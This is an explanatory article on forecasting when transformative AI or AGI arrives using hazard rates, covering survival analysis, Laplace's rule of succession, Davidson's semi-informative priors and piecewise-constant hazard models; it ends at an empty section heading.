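# Forecasting the arrival of transformative AI with a hazard rate that changes between eras

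## What does it mean to give the arrival of AGI a hazard rate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued it since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which is usually considered the start of the field of AI. People who forecast its arrival often give a single year, usually the median, by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes about timing. For example, two people who both give a median of 2040 may assign very different probabilities to AGI arriving by 2030 or by 2090.

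A complete forecast of when AGI will arrive can be written as a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next short stretch of time, given that it has not happened yet. Statisticians use hazard rates in survival analysis, the study of how long it takes until an event happens, such as a patient dying or a pump failing. For AGI, the forecaster states how likely it is to arrive in each future year if it has not arrived before then.

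### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

The survival probability S(t) is the probability that AGI has not arrived t years from now. (The term "survival" comes from medicine and has nothing to do with whether humanity survives AGI.) If AGI has not arrived today, S starts at 1 and can then only fall or stay level.

The hazard h(t) is the speed of that fall relative to what is left. Over a short interval of length d, the chance of arrival, given none before, is about h(t) × d. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from now until t, or in calculus terms its integral. One equation ties the three together:

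S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The exponential appears because chances of non-arrival multiply. The world reaches 2037 without AGI only if AGI fails to arrive in every month before then. If we divide a year with hazard h into n equal pieces, the chance that AGI arrives in none of them is (1 − h/n)^n, which approaches e^(−h) as n grows. Multiplying these factors over many years adds the yearly hazards in the exponent, and their sum is H(t).

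Suppose the hazard is a constant 3% a year, starting at the end of 2026. After ten years H is 0.30 and S is 0.741, so the chance that AGI has arrived is 25.9%. Adding ten annual chances of 3% would give 30%, which is too high because it counts the second year's 3% in full, even though AGI may already have arrived in the first year. After 34 years, the sum would exceed 100%. Over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, H reaches 2.22 and the chance of arrival is 89.1%, with 32.3 percentage points in 2027 to 2039 and 56.8 in 2040 to 2100. The remaining 10.9 points fall after 2100.

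A hazard is a rate, so it differs from the chance of arrival within a year. The gap hardly matters at a hazard of 3% per year, which gives a one-year chance of 2.96%, but the gap grows with the rate. A hazard of 1 per year gives a 63% chance of arrival within the year, rather than 100%.

A constant hazard, however small, also makes arrival certain eventually, because the cumulative hazard H grows without limit. A forecaster who thinks AGI may be impossible needs a hazard that falls fast enough to keep H finite. If they put 10% on "never", H must level off at about 2.3.

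### Hazard and points per year

Many published forecasts are curves that show how probability spreads over calendar years. The height of such a curve, in points per year, is the share of today's total probability that falls in a given year. It equals the survival probability at the start of the year multiplied by the hazard, which is the chance of arrival within that year given no arrival before. With the hazard fixed at 3%, the points fall steadily because the survival probability shrinks each year.

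| Year | Survival probability at start of year | Hazard | Points in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100% | 3% | 2.96 |
| 2036 | 76.3% | 3% | 2.26 |
| 2050 | 50.2% | 3% | 1.48 |
| 2075 | 23.7% | 3% | 0.70 |
| 2100 | 11.2% | 3% | 0.33 |

In this example, AGI is a ninth as likely to arrive in 2100 as in 2027 because, in most of the futures the forecaster considers, it arrived long before 2100. AI research doesn't get any harder, so a curve that peaks early and then declines doesn't show that the forecaster expects progress to slow.

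The hazard can even rise while the percentage points assigned to each year fall. If 40% of the probability is left at the start of some later year and the hazard has doubled to 6%, that year gets 2.3 points, still fewer than 2027. A forecast that gives every year the same number of points also implies a rising hazard. Someone who gives one point to each year from 2027 to 2100, and keeps 26 points for later or never, assigns a 1% chance to 2027. By the start of 2100 only 27 points remain, so one point is a 3.7% chance of arrival that year if AGI has not arrived already.

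The points given to a period also change as time passes without AGI, because the forecaster has to redistribute the whole probability over the years still to come. Under the constant 3% hazard, a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives 19.2 points to the decade 2037 to 2046. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036 and the forecaster still believes in the 3% hazard, they should give that decade 25.9 points.

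### One event that nobody has seen

If an actuary follows 1,000 patients for a year and 30 die, the hazard for that year is about 3%. For the second year, the actuary divides the new deaths by the number of patients still alive at its start. Some patients leave the study early or outlive it. Statisticians call their records censored, because the death comes at some unknown time after the last observation, but these patients count among those at risk until then. Adding the yearly ratios gives an estimate of the cumulative hazard.

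Applied to AGI, this method gives a hazard rate of zero, which is not a credible forecast. The estimate is zero because there is only one subject, and its record ends at the present, before the event has happened.

The absence of AGI so far is still evidence against high rates. If the hazard had been constant since 1956, the chance of seventy years without AGI would be exp(−70h). That is about 1 in 1,100 for a hazard of 10% a year, 12% for 3%, 50% for 1%, and 93% for 0.1%. The absence of AGI over that period therefore nearly rules out a constant 10% and makes 3% somewhat doubtful. It favours 0.1% over 1% by less than two to one, even though a 1% hazard implies a 52% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 0.1% hazard implies only 7%. All of this assumes that one rate held throughout. If the conditions of research changed a few years ago, only the years since then bear directly on today's rate.

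The hazard of AGI is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson writes that the probabilities are "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Davidson imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much labour and computing power went into AI research, and that AGI does not yet exist. He then asks what probability of AGI by a given year would be reasonable for this person. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the chance of success as fixed but unknown, and then replaces its assumptions with judgments about how quickly comparable technologies arrived. Depending on those judgments, the same record of failure up to the end of 2020 gave a probability between 1% and 18% for AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson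 expects others who use the method to get different results.

A hazard rate is only as reliable as the judgment behind it, and that spread might suggest that it lends false precision to a guess. But it still constrains a forecaster, because the probabilities for the 2030s and for 2100 have to come from the same hazard curve. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 95% chance by 2100 is committed to a hazard that averages 0.8% a year until 2039 and 4.7% a year from then until 2100, and should explain why it rises nearly sixfold.

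### Does AGI have a date?

A time-to-event model requires an event that happens at a specific time. Critics can object that the arrival of AGI is not such an event, because AI systems gain abilities one by one, people use the term differently, and no measurement will show when AGI has arrived.

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AGI is a vague concept but argues that it is still useful. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and forecasters to hikers who see it from below. As the hikers climb, the air turns hazy and visibility falls gradually. None of them can name the step that took them into the cloud, though much later they all agree that they have come out above it. The concept of the cloud still helped them, because it led them to rope themselves together for the stretch of poor visibility. It helped most while they were planning the route and least in the haze at the edge.

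In 2026 a good many people think AGI is arriving or has already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. They take general intelligence to mean breadth and depth, not perfection or universality, according to the summary by Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It was also Huang's second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted.

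Others would date the arrival of AGI years earlier or later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came with language models, as he had argued in a 2023 essay. Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, two pioneers of AGI research, told Musser that today's systems still fall short. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a scale of levels on which current systems count as "emerging" but not yet as "competent" AGI.

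This disagreement is more about which event to date than about what the machines can do. The worked examples assume that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, so they use a demanding threshold, under which AI must be able to do virtually any cognitive task at no more than a human's cost. Even that threshold leaves room for argument about whether separate systems can be counted together. Davidson's definition counts a collection of narrower systems that together cover all the tasks, whereas the AGI Society, which was judging a claim about one model, declined to credit Astra with a proof that a different OpenAI model had produced. Defining the threshold as a test score also leaves room for argument, because the score can depend on the software used with the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter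 that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

The model treats each threshold as a separate event with its own survival curve. In July 2026, the median forecasts on the forecasting platform Metaculus were September 2027 for "weakly general AI" and November 2030 for "general AI", two milestones that Metaculus defines itself. Under a constant hazard, the median wait is 0.693 divided by the hazard. The wait for the second milestone is nearly four times as long, so its hazard is just over a quarter as high. Two forecasters who agree about AI can therefore give hazards that differ by this much if they are forecasting different milestones.

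A dispute over definitions that shifts the arrival date by a few years can distort a forecast for the 2030s but barely affects one for the century. If the looser threshold has the same 3% hazard as before and the stricter one is always reached three years later, the looser event has a 32.3% chance of happening by the end of 2039 and the stricter one 25.9%. By the end of 2100, the chances are 89.1% and 88.1%.

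If someone thinks AGI may already be here, their survival curve, S, should start below 1. With a 20% credence that AGI has already arrived, S starts at 0.8, and a 3% hazard puts 71.3 percentage points of probability in the years 2027 to 2100 instead of 89.1. No future hazard should include the 20 points assigned to the past.

A moving threshold for AGI distorts estimates of the hazard rate more than a vague one does. Musser describes how the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after each advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, while the leading AI companies now try to erase it. Raising the threshold extends the time recorded without AGI, whatever machines can do, and lowering it produces a burst of announcements that looks like a jump in the hazard rate. The declarations of September 2026 are therefore poor evidence that the hazard rate rose that month.

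Ord chooses his threshold to suit its purpose. He wants to know how long people have to prepare, so he forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. His median for it is 2038. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord concedes that each of these milestones is vague and that they might fall years apart. But he argues that a precise milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, leaves the forecaster with another difficulty, which is working out how that date relates to the deadline that matters. The forecaster may also get stuck on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Ord's argument seems right for planning,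 but a vague threshold makes the forecast hard to check later, because people can't agree on the year it was met.

After defining the event, the forecaster has to choose a shape for the hazard rate h(t). The hazard may be constant. It may drift, because research effort grows a little every year or because each further failure lowers the forecaster's estimate. Or it may jump when the conditions of AI research change, giving each era its own rate. All three shapes can give the same probability for 2027. Which one suits AGI, and how much probability does the choice move between the 2030s and the end of the century?

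## What hazard does Laplace's rule imply for AGI?

Laplace's rule of succession is the best-known way to forecast an event that has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past n days. Under his rule, that person should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the sun rising tomorrow, which leaves a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it won't. Forecasters apply the same formula to AGI by counting years instead of days, so after n years of research without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Counting the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, that AGI arrives in 2027.

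### A fixed rate that the forecaster doesn't know

The rule treats each year as a trial that produces AGI with the same unknown probability p. Before the first trial, the forecaster considers all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, so p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. The average of p under this uniform prior is 1/2.

Failure is more likely when p is low, so each failed year shifts weight towards low values. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' theorem tells the forecaster to weight each value of p by that chance, and the forecast for the next year is the average of p under the new weights:

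∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is easier to remember as the share of successes after we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. The imaginary success keeps the forecast from being zero, as it was under the actuary's method.

Laplace's rule gives AGI a hazard that falls with each year that passes without AGI, from 1/2 for the first year to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, even though p never changes. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes the forecast for next year, which expresses a belief about p, from p itself.

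A simpler case shows why the forecast falls. Suppose p can only be 10% or 1%, and the forecaster starts by thinking these equally likely. The forecast for the first year is 5.5%. After 20 failed years, the 1% rate is nearly seven times as likely as the 10% rate, and the forecast is 2.2%. After 70 failed years, it is 1.01%. The forecast falls because the forecaster has learned which rate is more likely to be the true one, not because either rate has changed or AI research has become harder. The average of the possible rates, weighted by their current probabilities, is called the predictive hazard, and a forecaster who is unsure of the true rate should state this figure.

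After n years without AGI, the chance of t more years without it is the product of each year's chance of failure, with the hazard falling after every failure. Most of the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + t + 1).

### Why Davidson rejects his own 20%

Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AGI in 2021. He counted 64 years without AGI since 1956 and forecast the next 16, to the end of 2036. Under the rule, the chance of 16 more years without AGI is 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, though Davidson argued that nobody should believe this figure.

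His main complaint is that the rule's forecasts for the early years are too high. Someone who used it at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of effort and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956.

Davidson argues that the rule's absurdly optimistic forecast for 1957 still raises its forecasts today, even after seventy years of failure have lowered them. Under Laplace's rule, the record of failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But there was already reason for doubt before anyone had tried, because such projects usually take a long time. A forecaster who includes that reason gets lower probabilities at every later date too.

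He also complains that the answer depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The rule gives AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years if a trial lasts one year, 83% if it lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. These figures differ because the rule assigns a 50% chance of success to the first trial, whether that trial lasts a month or a decade. Trial length matters much less for forecasts made today. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 19.5% chance of AGI by 2036 with two-year trials and 20.0% with monthly trials.

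### A version without trials

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, fixed the problem of trial length. They illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want to estimate the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other uses ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The two disagree because they started from different priors without noticing. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

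The repair replaces the chance of success per trial with a hazard, so forecasters don't have to define a trial. Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior that stays the same whether the forecaster measures the hazard per year or per month. The only such prior gives each hazard λ a weight proportional to 1/λ. This prior works if the event has happened at least once. If the event has never happened, the prior puts so much weight near zero that the formula gives a 100% chance that it won't happen in any future period.

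They therefore add one imaginary success, as Laplace's rule does. They reach the same formula in two ways. One uses a weak version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. The other keeps Laplace's rule and cuts time into ever shorter trials. With k trials a year, the chance of t more empty years after T empty years is (kT + 1)/(kT + kt + 1), and as k grows this approaches

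S(t) = 1/(1 + t/T)

At the end of 2026, T for AGI is 70. The chance of no arrival in the 13 years to the end of 2039 is 70/83, so the chance of arrival is 15.7%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2100 is 51.4%, so the chance of arrival between 2040 and 2100 is 35.7%.

The predictive hazard behind these figures is 1/(T + t) per year. It starts at 1.43%, falls to 1.20% by the end of 2039 and reaches 0.69% by the end of 2100. A forecaster who was certain of a constant 1.43% hazard would give AGI a 16.9% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 65.3% chance by 2100. Learning from future failures therefore lowers the 2039 forecast by just over one percentage point and the 2100 forecast by 14.

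The cumulative hazard is the logarithm of 1 + t/T, which grows very slowly but without limit. Under this rule, AGI therefore arrives eventually, but there is a 6.5% chance that it takes more than a thousand years.

The formula also puts the median further wait at T years, so a forecaster who has already waited 70 years should expect a median wait of another 70. Davidson distrusts this reasoning in general. Someone who applied it to a month-old building would expect the building to stand for about another month, despite knowing that most buildings last much longer. The inference is reasonable only when the event has already taken far longer than anyone expected at the start.

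Sevilla and Erdil accept this limit. Their version is as aggressive as Laplace's when there was good reason to expect a long wait, and it becomes safe once the record is long enough to outweigh prior beliefs. Early in the record, their change makes the excess optimism slightly worse. After a single year without AGI, their formula gives a 91% chance of AGI within the next ten years, compared with 83% under Laplace's rule with yearly trials. Whether seventy years is a long enough record for AGI depends on how hard the problem looked in 1956, which neither version of the rule takes into account.

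### Four inputs instead of none

Davidson's framework has a place for it. He keeps the fixed but unknown p and lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule settles by default:

- The start date is when failures begin to count. Before it, the absence of AGI should be a poor guide to the chances afterwards.
- The trial definition is the unit of effort. It is a calendar year here, though Davidson also counts trials by growth in computing power and in research labour.
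- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year of effort, before any failure.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how fast failure lowers the estimate.

The formula for the predictive hazard follows from the same imaginary record as before. The forecaster starts with v imaginary successes among vN imaginary trials, so that the share of successes is 1/N. After n real failures there are v successes among vN + n trials. Dividing through by v gives

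E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here E(p), the average of p, is the chance of AGI in the next year. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. With one virtual success, the median wait from the start of research is N − 1 years, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years.

This formula adds N and n/v, so it is easy to see how much the prior and the record of failure each contribute to a forecast. With N at 300, v at 1 and 70 failures, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, where 300 comes from the prior belief that AGI is hard and 70 from the record. Under Laplace's rule, the record also contributes 70, but the prior contributes 2.

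The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly the hazard falls as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a century of failure lowers the hazard to 1/1100 with 0.1 virtual successes and to 1/200 with one, but only to 1/110 with ten. As v grows further, the hazard approaches a constant 1/100, regardless of the number of failures.

Davidson recommends values of v between 0.5 and 1. He thinks the hazard falls far too steeply when v is 0.1, because fifty years of failure would cut it to 1/600, and nobody who thought the annual chance was 1/100 should find fifty years of failure very surprising. He thinks it falls too slowly when v is 10. A century of failure has only a 37% chance at a steady 1/100 a year, so it should lower the hazard more.

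The choice of v, the number of virtual successes, matters most for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, reducing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers his forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4% and his forecast for 2100 from 33% to 23%.

The start date has a large effect under Laplace's rule. Starting the count in 1800 gives a 7% probability of AGI by 2036, and starting it in 2000 gives 43%. Davidson considers 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, and others might start the count as late as 2012. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the start date hardly matters. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the years of failure before 2000 had barely lowered the estimate.

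One could count every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. That lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson objects that technology advanced far less in an ancient year than it does in a year now. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years. Even Laplace's rule then gives a 5% to 7% chance of AGI by 2036. The correction seems right, but it gives up the assumption that every calendar year has the same chance of producing AGI.

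### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, but the evidence for it is thin. Davidson drew on four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
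| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About 10 such attempts, of which Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 to succeed in a ten-year period | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 if the expected number is under 0.25 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of resolution each year | About 1/170 |

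He considers the established scientific fields the most informative comparison and the conjectures the least, although the data on conjectures are the best of the four. He combines the four comparisons without a formula and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

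The 11 successes show how much the central value depends on judgment. If the median project really took 75 years, one virtual success would imply a first-trial probability of 1/76. But a list of successes leaves out projects that failed or are still going, and Davidson also believes that AGI requires an unusual number of separate achievements. He lowers the figure to 1/300 for these two reasons, but no data determine how large the reduction should be.

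Davidson has a better argument against very high first-trial probabilities. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 20% credence that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures up to 2020 raise that credence to 67%, because AGI should have arrived by then if it were possible. With 1/300, they raise it only to 23%. Davidson finds the larger shift implausible, and takes this as a strong reason to stay below 1/20 and a weak reason to stay below 1/100.

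### The forecasts, then and now

With one-year trials starting in 1956, Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 1% if the first-trial probability is 1/1000, 4% if it is 1/300 and 9% if it is 1/100. Starting the trials in 2000 raises the last estimate to 12%.

His overall estimate of the probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. This blends one-year trials with trials counted in research labour and computing power, and it starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. It also gives less weight to any version that made AGI likely before 2020. More cautious inputs give 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more aggressive inputs give 18% and 35%.

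AGI did not arrive by 2025, and Davidson had calculated that in that case his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would remain. The table extends the one-year versions to the end of 2026, using one virtual success throughout, and compares them with Sevilla and Erdil's rule.

| Rule | Predictive hazard in 2027 | Points in 2027–2039 | Points in 2040–2100 | Points after 2100 |
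|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant Laplace, T = 70 | 1.43% | 15.7 | 35.7 | 48.6 |
| First-trial probability 1/100, start in 2000 | 0.79% | 9.4 | 27.8 | 62.8 |
| First-trial probability 1/100, start in 1956 | 0.59% | 7.1 | 23.3 | 69.5 |
| First-trial probability 1/300, start in 1956 | 0.27% | 3.4 | 13.3 | 83.3 |
| First-trial probability 1/1000, start in 1956 | 0.09% | 1.2 | 5.3 | 93.5 |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 16.7% chance by 2100. Laplace's rule makes it 4.6 times as likely by 2039 but only about three times as likely by 2100, because the hazard under Laplace's rule halves over the century. In the 1/300 case, the hazard stays nearly constant, falling from 0.27% to 0.23%. AGI is therefore 3.9 times as likely to arrive in the 61 years after 2039 as in the 13 years before, compared with 2.3 times under Laplace's rule.

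In Davidson's framework, the long record of failure to build AGI cannot by itself justify a probability much below 5% that AGI arrives by 2036, though people often cite that record to argue that AGI must be far off. Someone who gives 1% must have expected from the outset that AGI would take many centuries. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, for example, seventy years of failure lower the hazard only to 1/1070. The record does more to rule out confident forecasts of early arrival, because failure lowers the hazard most when the first-trial probability is high.

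All of these rules ignore what AI systems can do. Davidson left that evidence out so that readers could add it to a neutral starting point. In 2021 he thought the omission made the forecasts for the next few years too high, because the systems of the time could not run a company or conduct scientific research. AI systems have become much more capable since then, and by the end of 2026 the omission is more likely to make the forecasts too low than too high.

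### The Pareto prior

By 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had produced a forecast with a similar shape, but for a different event, in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *New Paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, they wanted to know when it would become clear how much further progress AGI requires. They compared this to the moment when a plane starts taxiing to the runway, some time before take-off.

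For the wait until then, they proposed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a wait longer than x falls as a power of x. After T years without success, the chance of another t is [T/(T + t)]^α. When α is 1, this is the formula that Sevilla and Erdil later recommended. Davidson found in simulations that α has the same role as his number of virtual successes, and that all versions of his framework resemble a Pareto distribution once n/v is much larger than N. At 1/300, n/v is 70 and N is 300, so the record is far from meeting that condition.

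A Pareto distribution puts more probability on the near future than a normal distribution with the same median, and Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people preparing for AGI should put more emphasis on short-term strategies. The Pareto hazard falls over time, while the normal hazard keeps rising. Under a normal distribution, a forecaster who had seen 500 years of failure would therefore grow more confident every year that AGI was about to arrive. Davidson considers that unreasonable, which seems right unless something other than the passing of time supports the confidence.

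He also objects to the Pareto distribution. It gives the same chance of success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure as in the next year after one year of failure. Like Laplace's rule, it therefore makes early success too likely, and a low first-trial probability corrects this.

### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the guide to Davidson's report posted on the forum LessWrong, called conclusions from this model worthless. The commenter argued that giving each year the same chance of success assumes researchers learn nothing from the years that fail. Nobody ran a trial in 1957 that might have produced AGI, and the commenter saw no clear-cut event that could count as a first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones.

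Another commenter defended the assumption of equal chances with Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, and each had about the same chance of working as the last. The critic answered that Edison's search came at the very end of the light bulb's development. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light. By the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy had made short-lived electric lamps, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about 40 years before Edison's. The chance of success may be roughly constant in the last few years of such a search, but over the full search it stays near zero until the prerequisites are in place and then climbs steeply.

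The critic has the stronger argument about the history. Davidson grants that the trials are unrealistic, but he argues in Appendix 12 of his report that the results don't depend on them. A forecaster can drop the trials and treat the framework as just a family of curves that spread probability over the years of effort. The results depend mainly on where the curve starts, how much the forecaster learns from failure and how much effort lies ahead. Davidson expects that keeping those judgments but choosing another reasonable family of curves would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He tried models in which AGI requires several steps, and their yearly chances of AGI came within that factor after a few decades of effort. He describes the argument as inconclusive.

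His comparison with two other hazard shapes supports this. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% in his preferred version, 5.2% if the hazard stays constant and 5.3% if every year adds the same number of percentage points. With 1/100, the figures are 8.9%, 15% and 16%. From the end of 2026 to 2100, the same two first-trial probabilities give 16.7% and 30.5% in his version, against 21.9% and 52.5% with a constant hazard. For a given first-trial probability, the estimates differ by less than a factor of two, though by 2100 the gap can reach 22 percentage points.

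All these shapes are smooth, and Davidson allows one exception to his claim: a model that singles out 2020 to 2036 as a period when AGI is much more or much less likely than before or after. He rejects such models because nobody in 1956 had grounds to pick out those years. This is fair for his isolated forecaster, who knows only the inputs to research. But a forecaster who has followed the research itself may well have such grounds. In the critic's history of the light bulb, the hazard did change this way, staying near zero for centuries and then rising within a few decades.

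## How is a hazard that jumps between eras built and updated?

A hazard that jumps is easiest to work with if it stays constant between the jumps. The forecaster cuts time into eras, gives each era its own rate, and chooses the break dates at which one rate gives way to the next. An era with rate h and length L adds h × L to the cumulative hazard, so over several eras

H = h₁L₁ + h₂L₂ + h₃L₃ + …

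and the survival probability is still e^(−H). Statisticians call this a piecewise-constant hazard, or a piecewise exponential model, because the survival curve is an exponential within each piece.

Suppose the hazard of AGI is 3% a year from 2027 through 2039 and 1% a year from 2040 through 2100. The first 13 years add 0.39 to the cumulative hazard H and the next 61 add 0.61, for a total of 1.00. AGI then has a 63.2% chance of arriving by the end of 2100, with 32.3 percentage points in the first period and 30.9 in the second. Swapping the two rates changes these to 12.2 and 73.7 points. The survival curve is continuous when the rate changes, but its slope jumps. With the drop from 3% to 1%, the probability of arrival falls from 2.06 points in 2039 to 0.67 in 2040.

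### A model built for many deaths

The model comes from medical statistics and from engineers' studies of how long machines last. *Piecewise Exponential Models for Survival Data with Covariates* (Friedman, 1982) sets out a general version, which divides the study period into intervals and gives each individual a constant hazard within each interval. The estimated rates are those that make the observed records most probable. Friedman also worked out how these estimates behave when the true hazard does not change in steps and the intervals become shorter and more numerous as the number of individuals grows.

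Leukaemia researchers often asked statisticians the narrower question of whether a failure rate is constant or changes once. Matthews and Farewell answered it in *On Testing for a Constant Hazard Against a Change-Point Alternative* (1982) with a test that compares how well the two descriptions fit the data. Such tests are tricky when the break date is unknown, because a researcher who tries every date will usually find one that seems to mark a jump. A forecaster who picks a break date for AI after seeing which years went well runs the same risk.

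Sertkaya and Sözer (2003), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Constant Hazard Model with a Change Point*, applied the model to 124 breast cancer patients, of whom 80 died during follow-up. The best-fitting break came 72 months after diagnosis. Before the break, 45 patients died in about 5,700 patient-months of observation, a hazard of 0.8% a month, and after it 35 died in about 1,300, or 2.7% a month. The later rate divided by the earlier one, called the jump ratio, is 3.4. On these counts, the data are more than 600,000 times as probable under the two rates as under the best-fitting single rate, though choosing the break date to fit the data inflates that figure.

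In a medical study, a cluster of deaths pushes the estimated hazard rate up, because each death multiplies the probability of the data by the hazard at that moment. The record for AGI contains no arrivals, so its probability is e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated so far. That probability is highest when every rate is zero, so years without AGI can lower the estimated hazard of an era but never raise it. A forecaster who believes that the hazard jumped upwards must therefore have other grounds, such as the growth in computing power or in what AI systems can do.

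### Restarting Laplace's clock

The crudest way to allow for a jump is to discard the record from before it. A forecaster who thinks AI research entered a new era in 2012, when deep learning began its rise, can start the record at the end of that year. In Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, S(t) = 1/(1 + t/T), this cuts the record T from 70 years to 14. The chance that AGI arrives is then 13/27, or 48.1%, by the end of 2039 and 74/88, or 84.1%, by the end of 2100. With the full record, the chances were 15.7% and 51.4%.

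Restarting the clock assumes that 56 years of failure are no evidence of how hard AGI is. That would be right if nobody could have built AGI before the break. Davidson considers a hypothesis of this kind, under which developers must be able to run a system as large as the human brain for at least two weeks to debug it. Failure was certain until they could afford that much computation, so it was not evidence of how hard AGI would be afterward. But someone who thinks only that research became more productive in 2012 can still learn from the earlier failures, because researchers were working on the same problem before and after, even if they later had better tools.

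The restart raises the forecast far more than anything that happened in AI in 2012 or 2013 could justify. At the end of 2012, the rule uses the full record and gives AGI a 1.8% chance of arriving in the next year. At the end of 2013, one year after the restart, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 2014.

A short record also worsens the rule's built-in optimism. The rule's one imaginary success makes the predictive hazard 1.4% with a 70-year record, but 1/14, or 7.1%, with a 14-year record.

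Most of the rise to 48.1% comes from this imaginary success, and very little comes from dropping the old failures. If we replace Laplace's prior with Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, dropping everything before 2013 raises the predictive hazard only from 1/370 to 1/314. The chance of AGI rises from 3.4% to 4.0% by 2039 and from 16.7% to 19.1% by 2100.

Dropping past failures raises a forecast a lot only if they had lowered it a lot. When Davidson counted trials by growth in research labour instead of by calendar year, moving the start of the count from 1956 to 2000 raised his high-end estimate for 2036 from 15% to 25%. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, dropping past failures barely changes the forecast, so a forecaster who believes that the hazard rose in 2012 has to put the rise into the model.

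### Tying the new rate to the old one

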